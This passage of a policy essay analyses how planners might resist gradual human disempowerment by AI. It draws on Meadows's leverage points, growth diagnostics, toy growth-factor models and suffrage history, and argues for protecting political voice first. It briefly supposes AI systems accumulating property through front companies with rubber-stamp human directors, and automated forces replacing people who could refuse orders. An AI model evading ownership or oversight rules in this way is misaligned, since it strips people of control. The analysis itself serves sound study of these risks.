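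The method solves a harder problem than most planners face. In the invented example, each variable feeds back on itself, so the method would require controlling both, which doesn't help someone who can work on only one. It also includes any link that a scientific paper has suggested, whatever its strength, so a speculative link counts as much as an observed one. The right set of variables can also change. Rocha and Crépin simulated 9,600 networks of polluted lakes and 9,600 of harvested populations, with a manager who knew the right variables at the start. In many settings the networks recovered only partly, probably because the flows between places changed direction.

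### Sensitive intervention points

In climate research, J. Doyne Farmer and co-authors proposed in 2019 searching for sensitive intervention points, where a modest push could have a large effect. *Sensitive intervention points*, by Mealy, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues (2023), develops the idea and describes three kinds. One is a threshold, such as the price at which solar power becomes cheaper than coal. Another is a well-connected actor in a network, such as a bank whose failure would bring down others. The third is a moment when change is unusually easy, such as the period before Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008. A planner can "kick" the system over a threshold, for instance with a temporary subsidy, or "shift" the rules it runs on.

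Mealy and colleagues score each proposal on its trigger potential, its impact and its risk. Trigger potential is how easy the proposal is to put into effect and how hard it would be to reverse. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2011, for example, and a new government repealed it in 2014. Impact covers the size of the effect relative to its cost, whether it spreads, and how fast it comes. This scoring is useful here because a proposal can target a link that is easy to change but matters little, or one that matters a lot but is hard to change.

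Mealy and colleagues used it to rate 20 proposals for cutting emissions. The highest priorities included investing in clean technologies whose costs keep falling, and making companies disclose their climate-related financial risks. They based the scores on published research, discussions with experts, and models where possible. They admit that the size of an effect is hard to calculate without a model that can handle thresholds, and that rough estimates may have to do.

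The approach may work less well for disempowerment, because crossing the most obvious threshold would make the problem worse. Clean energy keeps getting cheaper, so a temporary subsidy can push it past fossil fuels, and market forces can then take over. If AI labor also keeps getting cheaper, a tax can only delay the point at which it costs less than a human clerk, and the tax has to rise every year to keep doing so. Thresholds in social behavior look more promising. If enough large employers promised to keep a person in charge of dismissals, the rest might follow. Mealy and colleagues cite experiments in which a committed minority of about 25% could change a group's view. But a company may save money by breaking such a promise, an incentive the people in those experiments presumably didn't have.

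The evidence for these points is also weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (Eker, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 36 studies of social thresholds and sensitive intervention points. Most looked at one system at a time, described only the reinforcing loops that the researchers hoped to use, and presented their evidence as narrative. Such studies can miss opposing effects. In Eker and colleagues' example, a campaign against fossil fuels can spread through social pressure but also provoke polarization and resistance from industry.

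### Looking for a binding constraint

Development economists face a similar problem, since a poor country may have bad roads, weak courts, expensive credit and too few engineers at once. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) thought that giving governments a long list of reforms was seldom helpful, because governments have limited administrative and political capacity. They proposed looking for the binding constraint, which *Diagnosing human capital as a binding constraint to growth* defines as the distortion whose removal would yield the most growth. A decisive link is similar, but it is defined by its effect on the growth factor rather than on growth.

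The search follows a decision tree. If firms invest too little, the economist checks whether credit is expensive or the returns on investment are low. If returns are low, the economist then checks whether investment produces little, for instance because workers lack skills, or whether investors can't keep what it produces, for instance because officials take bribes. Each answer rules out some branches, so the economist doesn't have to measure everything.

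Practitioners look for four signs that a constraint is binding:

- Its price is high. If credit is the problem, interest rates should be high.
- When it loosens or tightens, growth responds.
- People go to a lot of trouble to get around it, as when firms buy their own generators because the power supply is unreliable.
- Those who depend on it least do best. A visitor to a desert sees camels and no hippopotamuses, and could infer that water is scarce without measuring the rainfall.

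An economist can find these signs without a model, using interest rates, company surveys and comparisons between industries. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) call their guide, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, a "mindbook" rather than a handbook because it suggests how to think about the problem without prescribing steps. The signs can conflict, and the economist has to judge how strong each one is. Loosening one constraint can also do harm while others remain. Dani Rodrik's slides *Why and how growth diagnostics* give the example of freeing exports in a country with weak property rights, which can lead people to overuse a resource that nobody owns.

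The fourth sign could help test the link from lost income to lost political influence. In a country where AI has replaced many office workers, legislators might pay less attention to ordinary people. Lost wages might be the cause, because unions have less money and fewer members. Or legislators might be consulting AI systems instead of constituents, in which case restoring wages would do little for people's influence. Retired people on pensions don't depend on wages, so a researcher could compare them with workers. If unions now win fewer changes to bills while pensioners' associations win as many as before, lost income is probably the main cause. If both have lost about equally, the cause is more likely in the legislature.

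Pensioners also vote more reliably in many countries, so the researcher should compare how much each group's influence changes rather than its level. Unions were losing members in many places long before AI, so the researcher would also need districts with little automation for comparison. The test only works for a while, because taxes on wages pay for many pensions.

Economists using growth diagnostics can also check whether a country's growth rate rose after a reform. But people's loss of influence has no agreed measure, so a planner trying to prevent disempowerment could loosen the right constraint and not be able to tell.

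### Why the numbers are missing

Nobody has estimated a, b, c and d for AI and a real society. Someone would first have to measure both losses on scales that stay consistent over time, and the indicators available so far are poor. Ordinary economic statistics such as GDP might even show a gain while people were losing influence, since Kulveit and colleagues expect that relative disempowerment could come with rapid growth.

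Estimating the links would be hard even with good measures. In *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data*, Roman, Soloviy and Kubeczko (2026) attempted a similar estimate for Europe's transition to clean energy. They took data from 2005 to 2025 on ten indicators, including emissions, digitalization, policy and wellbeing, and used an algorithm to select the few relationships that best explained how each indicator changed. They treat the results as hypotheses about causes and warn against reading individual coefficients as precise causal estimates.

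Even if every relationship were linear, ten indicators would have 100 possible links between them, counting each indicator's effect on itself. Yearly figures over that period supply only 20 changes per indicator. Data on AI would be scarcer still, because capable systems have been in wide use for only a few years. Several losses would also rise together for the same reason, such as cheaper AI, and an algorithm could easily mistake this for one loss causing another.

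Past relationships may not last, either. A researcher could estimate how much lost income reduced political influence when factories closed in the 1980s, but governments then still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so the estimate may not apply if AI reduces that need. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) concedes that the field has done too little to establish when a causal structure holds and for how long, and warns that models presented without discussing this can mislead people.

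Existing accounts of the whole process describe the links qualitatively. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), for example, describes economic, political and other losses that amplify one another. It expects people's economic agency to become vestigial "within decades" and democracy to lose its substance over thirty years. These timelines depend on how strong the links are, but the paper doesn't give their strengths, so a reader can't tell from it which link to weaken first.

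### Choosing when the ranking is unstable

A planner can still use ranges. Suppose experts agree roughly on b and c but not on whether economic or political losses persist longer. The planner can compute the growth factor for each view, with b still at 0.4 and c at 0.3:

| Intervention | a = 0.9, d = 0.5 | a = 0.7, d = 0.7 | a = 0.5, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Cut a by 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
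| Cut b by 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Cut c by 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Cut d by 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Cutting c is the best choice only in the middle column, but it brings the growth factor below 1 in all three. In each outer column, the best choice is only 0.02 better than cutting c, while a planner who guessed wrong between a and d would face losses that grow by 6% a period. Cutting c is therefore the robust choice, meaning it does acceptably well whichever view is right, so the planner doesn't need to settle the experts' disagreement first.

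This depends on how far the money can reduce each number. If it cuts whichever number the planner chooses by only a third, cutting c leaves the growth factor at 1.05 in both outer columns, while cutting the larger of a and d lowers it to 0.90. In that case, it's worth paying to find out which loss persists longer. A planner should redo the table with different cost assumptions before calling a choice robust, and should fund research mainly where the answer could change the choice.

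Small trials can supply some of the missing numbers. A government could, for example, give unions a vote on automation in the hospitals of a few regions and track wages and union influence there and in similar regions. The planner should decide in advance which results would change the ranking. A trial that ends after one period can mislead, since in the invented example economic losses fell from 10 to 9 before they started growing. Trials also miss links that run through national politics. A regional trial can test whether stronger unions protect wages, but a region usually can't change national labor law, and national companies can move the automated work to a region outside the trial.

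## Judge how deep an intervention reaches

A planner who has picked a link usually has several ways to weaken it. To weaken the link from a company's wealth to its influence over legislators, for example, a legislature could lower the cap on donations, make lobbyists publish whom they meet, or bar officials from joining companies they used to regulate. Campaigners could try to change what voters tolerate. Donella Meadows compared options like these by how much of the system each one alters. In 1997 she published a list of nine places to intervene, which she expanded to twelve in *Leverage Points* (1999), ordered from those she thought weakest to strongest.

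*Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Abson, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) groups the twelve places into four classes. They were writing about environmental policy, where they thought many interventions were easy and tangible but weak. The table adds a proposal against disempowerment to each class.

| Class | Meadows's places, weakest first | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12. Numbers, such as taxes and standards; 11. Buffers; 10. Physical structure | Raise the tax rate on AI revenue |
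| Feedbacks | 9. Delays; 8. Strength of balancing loops; 7. Strength of reinforcing loops | Let people appeal an AI decision to an official who can reverse it |
| Design | 6. Information flows; 5. Rules; 4. Power to change the system's structure | Keep a public register of government AI; restrict who may own or direct AI systems |
| Intent | 3. Goals; 2. Paradigm, the shared beliefs behind the goals; 1. Power to step outside any paradigm | Change what firms or states try to maximize |

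### Parameters

*Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence* describes parameters as the relatively mechanistic characteristics that policymakers typically target. If a legislature raises a tax on AI revenue from 10% to 15%, the government collects more money, but the same companies decide what to automate and the same people write the next law. Meadows thought that most political argument was about numbers like these, and that changing them rarely changed how a system behaved. She made an exception for numbers that cross a threshold beyond which a deeper part of the system starts to change.

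Creating the tax is a deeper intervention than raising it, because it gives the state a claim it did not have. If the law also requires the state to pay the revenue out to citizens automatically, those payments grow with AI revenue, which creates a new feedback. So "tax AI" could belong to any of three classes, depending on what the bill does.

A buffer is a stock that is large compared with what flows in and out of it. Meadows noted that catastrophic floods are more common on rivers than on lakes. A welfare agency would have a buffer if it kept enough trained caseworkers to handle claims by hand for several months, though it would have to pay them even in years when nothing went wrong. Physical structure is easiest to get right before anyone builds it. If an agency buys a computer system that doesn't let staff process claims without the AI model, it may be stuck with that system for a decade.

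### Feedbacks, and whether to slow or to correct

A right of appeal is a balancing loop. People appeal wrong decisions, officials reverse them, and the reversals give the agency a reason to fix the software. The right doesn't change the agency's rules or purpose, so it ranks below interventions that do. Its strength depends on details such as how many officials hear appeals and whether they have time to read each file.

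Meadows advised that slowing a reinforcing loop usually does more good than strengthening a balancing loop that opposes it. In her comparison, someone driving too fast should slow down before asking for better brakes. She called antipoverty programs weak balancing loops that oppose the strong reinforcing loops by which the rich get richer. She preferred measures that weaken those reinforcing loops directly, such as inheritance taxes and good public schools.

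We can test this advice with an invented example. Suppose AI displaces 100,000 office workers this year, and the number grows by 30% a year because each firm that automates pressures its rivals. A retraining program finds new jobs for 60,000 people a year and accepts only people displaced that year. The government can either double the program or slow that growth to 15% a year, for instance by ending tax breaks for replacing staff. The table shows the total number of people left without a new job.

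| Choice | After 5 years | After 6 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 604,000 | 916,000 | 1,906,000 |
| Double the program | 324,000 | 576,000 | 1,446,000 |
| Slow the growth | 374,000 | 515,000 | 893,000 |

Doubling the program is better for the first five years, after which slowing the growth is better. A government that expects to be judged at the next election would therefore double the program, which Meadows advised against.

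The result also depends on the program having a fixed size. If a law guaranteed new jobs to 80% of the people displaced each year, the program would grow with the problem. Until the fourteenth year, fewer people would miss out each year than under slower growth. But in the thirteenth year the program would have to find jobs for nearly 1.9 million people, which is hard to believe. In the earlier two-variable example, too, the best choice was faster recovery from economic losses, which often means a stronger balancing loop. So the advice is a good default against a fast-growing loop, especially when the correction can't grow with it, but a planner should still do the arithmetic.

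Meadows also gave this advice because slower growth gives every balancing loop more time to work, including ones the planner hasn't thought of. This reason is strong while unions can still strike and courts can still overrule ministers, but weaker once those protections have worn away, because fewer balancing loops are left to work in the extra time.

### Design

Abson and colleagues use "design" for the social structures and institutions that manage feedbacks and parameters. Meadows's best example of an information flow is a 1986 US law that made factories report the hazardous pollutants they released. The reporting rule set no limits on emissions, yet Meadows says they had fallen 40% by 1990, partly because companies were ashamed to be on lists of the worst local polluters. (The factories estimated their own emissions, so some of the fall may have been on paper.)

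A public register of AI use in government would work the same way. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020 that describe algorithms their city departments use. But officials may feel no shame about using AI, and many residents will be glad if they get answers sooner. To protect people's influence, a register would have to include facts people could act on, such as who can switch a system off and how a resident can challenge its decisions.

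A rule on who may own or direct AI systems ranks higher because it applies to every later transaction. Without the limit on AI ownership that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, AI systems could in principle accumulate property and use the income to buy more. A rule about direction could require every ministry to name an official with the authority and technical means to overrule its AI systems. Both rules are easy to obey on paper. An AI system could trade through a company whose human director signs whatever the system proposes, and the ministry official could approve everything. Meadows advised looking at who has power over the rules, which here includes whoever writes the legal definitions of "own" and "direct".

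Place 4 is the power to add to or change the system's structure. A law that let residents call a citizens' assembly on any AI system their city uses would belong here. It would give people a way to respond to problems nobody has foreseen, though it would not itself set any rules for AI.

### Intent

Goals rank near the top because people adjust everything else to serve them. Suppose a welfare agency's goal is to lower the cost of each claim. Its managers will use the AI register to look for tasks they haven't automated yet, and they will staff the appeals office as thinly as the law allows. If the goal were correct decisions that claimants can understand and contest, managers would use the same register and appeals office differently. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the UN's development goals, describes the classes as nested, with goals and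 beliefs shaping institutions, institutions determining the feedbacks, and the feedbacks determining which numbers anyone can usefully adjust.

A state might change its goal by judging economic policy on whether citizens keep their bargaining power as well as on GDP. Changing the paradigm would mean weakening a belief behind the current goal, such as the belief that machines should do any task they can do more cheaply than people. The top place, stepping outside every paradigm, is hard to connect with any policy. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?* left it out when sorting plans because local governments were unlikely to intervene there, and a planner working on disempowerment can reasonably do the same.

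### Where placements go wrong

Proposals with the same name can differ in depth. *Changes in the transformative potential of action proposals in Finnish Red Lists* uses Meadows's places to sort proposals for protecting threatened species, and its examples put public outreach at several places. Outreach that helps people value worldviews other than their own goes at the top. Outreach about conservation successes that benefited a community goes at place 7, because it can encourage more people to join in, which brings more successes. "AI literacy" programs also vary in depth. One might teach office workers to write better prompts, and another might teach residents how to contest an automated decision.

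Depth also depends on which system the planner has in mind. Black, Leventon and Anderson (2023) note in *Nudging leverage points* that a deep leverage point for one person may be shallow in the wider system that has to change. For example, a hospital's goal of keeping nurses in charge of care could change almost everything inside the hospital but hardly affect how the health ministry buys AI.

Grouping interventions into four classes can hide differences too. The obesity study kept Meadows's longer list because a broad class such as "system structure" covers physical structures, relationships and information flows, which probably need different interventions. "Design" has the same problem because it covers both a register that a city can publish on a website and a ban on AI ownership that needs courts and investigators.

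### Reasons to distrust the order

The main problem is that nobody has measured whether the list's order is right. Meadows wrote the first version on a flip chart during a meeting about global trade, drawing on decades of experience with models. She called the list tentative and its order "slithery", and said every item had exceptions that could move it up or down. Product on Purpose's *Systems map / Leverage points*, a guide for product designers, identifies only one direct attempt to validate the list, Vodonick's 2014 study of three cohousing communities over two years. Three communities are too few to show whether, say, changes to rules generally do more than changes to information.

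Sustainability researchers have often used the scale, but mostly to classify interventions. *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Riechers, Dorninger and colleagues, 2019) systematically reviewed research on interventions in food and energy systems and found that deep points rarely came up. This supports the claim that deep options get too little attention, but it also means there are few results from which to learn whether deep interventions work.

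Deep points are also the hardest to change. Meadows expected systems to resist change more strongly at deeper points, and *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* gives some reasons. Deep changes are less tangible, threaten established interests, and often need many people to act together. A planner therefore has to multiply the size of an effect by the chance of achieving it. If a register has a 60% chance of success and an attempt to change a country's economic goal has a 1% chance, the attempt would have to do more than 60 times as much good if it succeeded to be the better use of the same money.

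"Change the paradigm" may not describe an action anyone can take. A foundation can fund things like books, teachers, films and lawsuits, but it has no good way to tell which of these will change what people believe. Black and colleagues report that the deepest leverage points are the hardest to devise interventions for and the hardest to measure. Meadows advised people to keep pointing out the failures of the old paradigm and to put those who hold the new one in positions of visibility and power. The second suggestion is concrete enough to fund, but any political faction works this way, including one that wants AI to replace officials.

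*Stop Using Leverage Points*, a newsletter essay, objects to the metaphor. It describes a development agency that paid a university to diagram feedback loops in an African country. Researchers picked out the most influential variables, and the agency then took each one out of the diagram and drew a straight line of effects from it to the result it wanted. This left out the loops that might have counteracted the intervention. Funders run a serious risk of the same mistake, since grant applications usually ask for a straight line of effects. A planner can reduce the risk by keeping the full diagram beside the plan. Systems Thinking Alliance's *Transforming systems with leverage points* also criticizes Meadows's framework for neglecting power and institutional limits. This matters a great deal for disempowerment, because the people best placed to change the rules on AI may be the ones who gain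 from leaving them alone.

### Why depth is still worth asking about

Shallow measures can leave the cause of a problem in place or strengthen it. Black and colleagues give the example of carbon offsets, which let companies pay for their emissions without questioning why they emit so much. A tax on AI revenue could have a similar effect if it gave the government a financial interest in that revenue growing. Deep changes may also last longer. The urban food study argues that they can remove the pressure on a system to return to its old behavior, whereas a new government can reverse a tax change in its first budget.

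Shallow measures can also lead to deep ones. Fischer and Riechers (2019), in *A Leverage Points Perspective on Sustainability*, argue that a superficial intervention sometimes prepares the way for a deeper change, and sometimes won't work until the deeper change has happened. Manlosa, Schultner and colleagues, in *Leverage points for improving gender equality and human well-being*, studied southwestern Ethiopia after formal institutions concerning gender had changed. People there saw visible gaps between men and women narrow, for instance as more women took part in public activities, and this helped bring about further change. The sequence began with formal institutions, which belong to design, so it is better evidence that changes at different depths help one another than that a planner can begin with something trivial. The findings also rely on people's perceptions.

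Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a method in *‘Chains of leverage’ as way to identify and foster transformative potential*. A chain of leverage is a set of elements at different depths, from parameters to intent, that reinforce one another. The researcher lists the system's elements by depth, marks which are dominant and which are suppressed or disruptive, looks for chains among them, and decides which elements to strengthen, weaken or add.

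Riechers and colleagues applied the method to farming in Jimma, a zone of about three million people in southwestern Ethiopia, and found two competing chains. The national government wanted productivity and cash flow, and had formal plans to get them. Many local farmers wanted secure, shared livelihoods, and had long-standing customs of sharing labor and knowledge. The national chain was wearing away the local one. Riechers and colleagues suggest strengthening the customs and connecting them to national policy, while weakening the plans that override them. They based the analysis partly on their long knowledge of the region and didn't test whether the suggested changes would work. Many local people could name deep changes they wanted but felt unable to make them, which is close to how disempowerment would feel.

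The method also reveals the chains that speed up disempowerment. An agency might have a cost target, a contract that pays its software supplier for each claim handled without staff, and managers who believe automation is inevitable. Each of these supports the others, so if a planner changed only the contract, the target and the managers' belief would probably lead to another one like it.

A chain in the other direction might begin with a register. Residents learn that software rejects disability claims, a newspaper reports it, and the city council requires an official to review every rejection. The officials then see how often the cost target leads to bad decisions and argue for a different target. Any of these steps could fail. The register might also make things worse if councillors point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Someone who funds a register for what it might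 lead to should also pay for the next step, such as a reporter or a legal clinic that will use it.

### A version for technology companies

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, condensed Meadows's list into six levers for changing social media and similar products. From least to most powerful, they are:

1. Platform changes, such as a prompt to read an article before sharing it.
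2. Internal governance, such as paying employee bonuses for users' well-being instead of their engagement.
3. External regulation, such as the EU's data protection law.
4. Business models, such as subscriptions in place of advertising.
5. Economic goals, such as turning Facebook into a public benefit corporation.
6. The operating paradigm, as when cigarettes went from cool to lethal in the public mind over several decades.

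This version makes it clearer who would have to act. A product team can add a prompt, a board can rewrite the bonus plan, and only a legislature can pass a law. The center expects interventions with more leverage to be harder, and recommends working on several levers at once. It also notes that one company can change another's business model, as Apple did when it limited tracking on its phones and made surveillance-based advertising less profitable. An AI company that rents its models to other firms might have similar power over what those firms can automate.

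Not all of the examples apply to AI. A subscription removes a social media company's reason to keep people scrolling, but AI companies already sell subscriptions, and a customer who pays monthly for an AI clerk has good reason to use it instead of a human. A business model that protected workers' influence would have to earn more when people stayed involved, and it isn't obvious what that model would be.

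Changing companies' economic goals has already been partly tried. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI turned its business into one in 2025. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to. Both companies still compete to sell systems that do people's work. They might have behaved worse as ordinary corporations, so this doesn't prove that changing a company's goal is useless. But a new legal goal is probably a weak intervention if the people it should protect can't enforce it.

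The center calls its framework preliminary and offers no measurements to support the order, so it has the same weakness as the original list.

### Using the scale to find options

The scale works best as a checklist for finding options a planner has overlooked. It can't rank them by expected effect, because nobody has shown that a deeper intervention usually does more good for the same money.

For example, a legislator worried about automated welfare decisions might have five proposals that all set numbers, such as a minimum number of caseworkers or a maximum error rate. Using the scale, the legislator can see that none of them changes feedbacks, design or intent, and could then add a right of appeal, a rule that an official must be able to suspend the software, and a new target for the agency. Black and colleagues cite a finding that encouraging civil servants to think one leverage point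 deeper than their current focus can set off larger changes. This is easier than asking them to rethink the whole economy.

After that, the legislator should set aside the ranking and ask the same questions about every option: how much it would lower the growth factor, how likely it is to pass and survive, and what it would cost. The minimum number of caseworkers might still be the best choice, because it could be cheap to enforce and without caseworkers nobody would hear the appeals.

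## Weigh protecting political voice first

A legislator may have money and votes for only one kind of protection at first. Political voice is people's power to choose, constrain and remove those who govern, and the best reason to protect it first is that people can use it to repair other losses. If they lose their wages but can still replace the government, they can elect one that taxes AI companies and pays them an income. Without a political voice, they would keep that income only while the government wants to pay it.

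### Why a promise of income is not enough

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites who ran nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution, even though poor voters would tax them. The elites couldn't prevent a revolution with payments, they argue, because nobody had reason to believe the payments would last.

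In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that can revolt and seize the country's wealth. In quiet periods a revolution would destroy all of that wealth, so nobody revolts. In other periods, perhaps during a depression or after a lost war, enough would survive to make a revolt worthwhile. Every period follows the same steps:

1. Everyone learns whether revolution is a real threat.
2. The elite decides whether to give the poor the vote. If it doesn't, it sets the tax rate, and the state divides the revenue equally among everyone.
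3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax rate themselves.
4. People put their wealth to work and earn their incomes.

In a quiet period the elite sets the tax at zero, because nobody can make it do otherwise. When the poor threaten to revolt, it would rather pay them than give up power. But the poor know the payments will stop when the threat passes, so they compare occasional payments with what they could seize now. If the threat seldom returns, they revolt unless the elite offers something it can't withdraw. The vote is such an offer, because the poor majority will then set the tax in quiet periods too.

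Suppose, as an invented example, that the elite can pay each poor family at most 10 a year, and that a revolution would leave each family permanently better off by 5 a year. If the threat of revolution returns in one year out of five, a family that accepts this year's payment can expect an average of 2 a year afterwards, so it revolts. If the threat returns in four years out of five, the family can expect 8 a year and does not revolt. If poor families had the vote, each would get 10 every year, whether or not the threat returned.

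This means a well-organized majority is less likely to get the vote, because it can threaten the elite so often that the elite's promise of payments becomes believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while its parliament still couldn't appoint ministers. Britain and France, with weaker labor movements, extended the vote. Their 2018 paper *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* corrects the proposition that contains the cutoff between payments and votes, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction. The exact cutoff therefore deserves less trust than the reasoning about promises.

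Historians and political scientists also dispute how often events followed this pattern. In Britain, riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, as wanting to prevent "the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread him.

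In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 316 episodes of democratization between 1800 and 2015. He found that theories in which rulers deliberately choose democracy, including Acemoglu and Robinson's, may help explain up to about a third of them. A ruler's mistake probably contributed to 67% to 85% of the episodes, depending on how he defined democratization. For example, Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity, called a vote and lost it.

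Beyond this history, the commitment problem arises whenever one side can withdraw a promise and the other can no longer punish it. Suppose a government introduces a universal income during a year of mass layoffs and protests, and ten years later automated police can break up any protest before it grows. In the model, the threat of protest is then gone for good and the payments stop. Votes would still protect people if nobody could take them away, as Acemoglu and Robinson assume. They admit that coups happen, but think it is difficult to exclude people once they have votes and parties.

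### When the state replaces the wage

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Redistribution can repair one system by making people depend more on another that may itself be failing. They describe a state that taxes AI profits and pays the money to citizens who no longer earn wages. The citizens then need the state more than it needs them, which gives it economic leverage over them.

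A dismissed worker can look for another employer, while someone who lives on a state income has only one payer. A recipient may hesitate to join a protest against a ministry that can suspend their payments. Landlords once had this kind of power. Acemoglu and Robinson note that Prussians voted aloud and that landlords controlled the vote in rural Germany. A secret ballot limits such pressure, but it would give less protection if a government could infer people's votes from their messages and purchases.

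Still, depending on the state doesn't have to silence people. Retired people in many rich countries live mainly on public pensions, and politicians court them. They are safer than the citizens Kulveit and colleagues describe, because younger people still pay taxes, expect to retire one day and would defend the system. Retired people also usually have a legal claim to their pensions, so officials can't threaten to withhold them as easily as a grant renewed at a minister's discretion.

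A planner can therefore still support income payments, but should give people more control over the state as they come to depend on it. The law that creates the payments could delay any cut until after the next election and let recipients sue if their payments stop. These rules wouldn't help much if the courts had lost their independence or elections had become a formality, which is another reason to protect political voice early.

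### What people gained when they could vote

Some evidence that votes bring material gains comes from the American South. Beginning in 1890, Southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and other devices to stop Black citizens from voting. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned literacy tests in the seven Southern states that still used them. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) compared counties in those states with counties in four Southern states that had no tests, to see whether state money moved toward places with more Black residents after the ban.

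In the decade and a half after the ban on literacy tests, state funding per person grew 12.4% more in the average county of a former test state than in a comparison county with the same Black share of the population. Most state funding for localities paid for schools, though county figures can't show whether the money reached Black schools. The change came before most Black politicians won office, so existing officials were probably responding to new voters. *Black Empowerment and White Mobilization* reports that the ban also provoked a surge in white voter registration, concentrated where Black candidates had won seats on county commissions.

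Southern employers had wanted Black workers for generations before 1965, so a sudden need for their labor can't explain the timing. The opposite change around 1900, when Southern states took the vote away from Black citizens, supports this. Suresh Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Postbellum US South* found that the number of teachers per child then fell by 10% to 23% in Black schools but did not change significantly in white schools. Farm owners still needed Black workers, but this did not protect the schools.

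Brazil provides a cleaner test, because the people whose votes began to count already had the legal right to vote. Until the 1990s, voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials discarded large numbers of spoiled ballots. In 1998 the electoral authority gave electronic voting machines to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. The machines showed the candidate's photograph and warned people who typed a wrong number.

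*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compared Brazilian municipalities just above and below the size cutoff for electronic voting. The machines increased valid votes in state legislature elections by more than 10% of turnout. All municipalities used them by 2002, but states with many large municipalities had switched earlier. Using this difference in timing, Fujiwara estimated that the change raised state spending on health care by 34% over eight years. Among mothers with little schooling, the share with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points and the share of underweight births fell by half a point. He found no such effects for more educated mothers, who were more likely to use private care.

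The machines did not make employers or the army need poor Brazilians more, so the gain seems to come from voice alone. Some of it may come from more honest counting, since *Free or fair elections?* reports that the machines also stopped officials from adding votes to the tally sheets. Either way, the reform was modest. The authority mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the head designer called the fall in spoiled votes a surprise.

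Women's suffrage in the United States supports the same conclusion. Cascio and Washington cite Grant Miller's 2008 finding that it increased public health spending, and Fujiwara adds that it affected children's health. Women had long done essential work, much of it unpaid, so that work alone can't explain when they got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing social values, though women's work during the First World War may also have mattered. They also think that votes for women had little effect on redistribution, which is hard to reconcile with another study Cascio and Washington cite, which found that welfare spending rose after women could vote.

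Comparisons between countries are less consistent, and Fujiwara cites one that found no difference between the policies of democracies and autocracies. The studies within one country are more convincing because they compare places under the same national institutions. But in all of them, the state relied on its population for work, taxes and soldiers. They show that votes bring gains under those conditions, but not whether votes would help people whose work nobody needs, which is the planner's concern.

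### Whether votes would outlast the need for people

This gap leads to the main objection to putting voice first, which is that people may keep their votes only because rulers need the people themselves. If so, voice is a result of people's economic and military importance and can't replace it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once citizens pay less tax, a government will have less to lose by rolling back their rights. Police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd or to let a coup succeed, but automated forces might not refuse.

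In the earlier two-variable example, this objection means that c, the political loss caused by each point of economic loss, is high. If c were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the growth factor would be 1.23. Cutting d by 0.2, so that political influence recovers faster, would lower the factor to 1.17, while cutting c by 0.2 would lower it to 1.15. So a planner who takes the objection seriously should prefer measures that make influence depend less on income, such as public funding for campaigns, over measures that only repair damaged institutions.

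Some history counts against the simple version of the objection. France had universal male suffrage by 1849, but the next year it took the vote from 2.8 million men, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon seized power, although France needed workers and soldiers throughout. Black Southerners lost the vote while landowners depended on their labor. So people's usefulness doesn't guarantee them a political voice, and it isn't clear that it creates one. According to Treisman, Adam Przeworski's study of 348 extensions of the vote found weak or no statistical evidence that governments used them to motivate soldiers.

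None of this shows that people can keep their political voice if they are no longer useful. A ruler's mistake can bring down a dictatorship only if people can exploit it. They have often done so through strikes, mutinies and crowds, all of which AI could weaken.

A second reply is that rules can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one, even though few other governments could have relied so heavily on oil money. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and people choose Norway as an example because it turned out well. It shows that a democracy can survive a large income from something other than its citizens' work, but not how often one would.

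Rules also need somebody willing to enforce them. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution promised Black men the vote in 1870. The Supreme Court struck down one Southern method of keeping them from voting in 1915 and another in 1944, but literacy tests lasted until Congress acted in 1965. The officials who broke the rule ran the elections, and the people it protected couldn't vote them out. If automation weakened voters everywhere in a country at once, there might be no stronger outside authority to step in. This is the best argument for entrenching protections for political voice while courts and voters can still enforce them.

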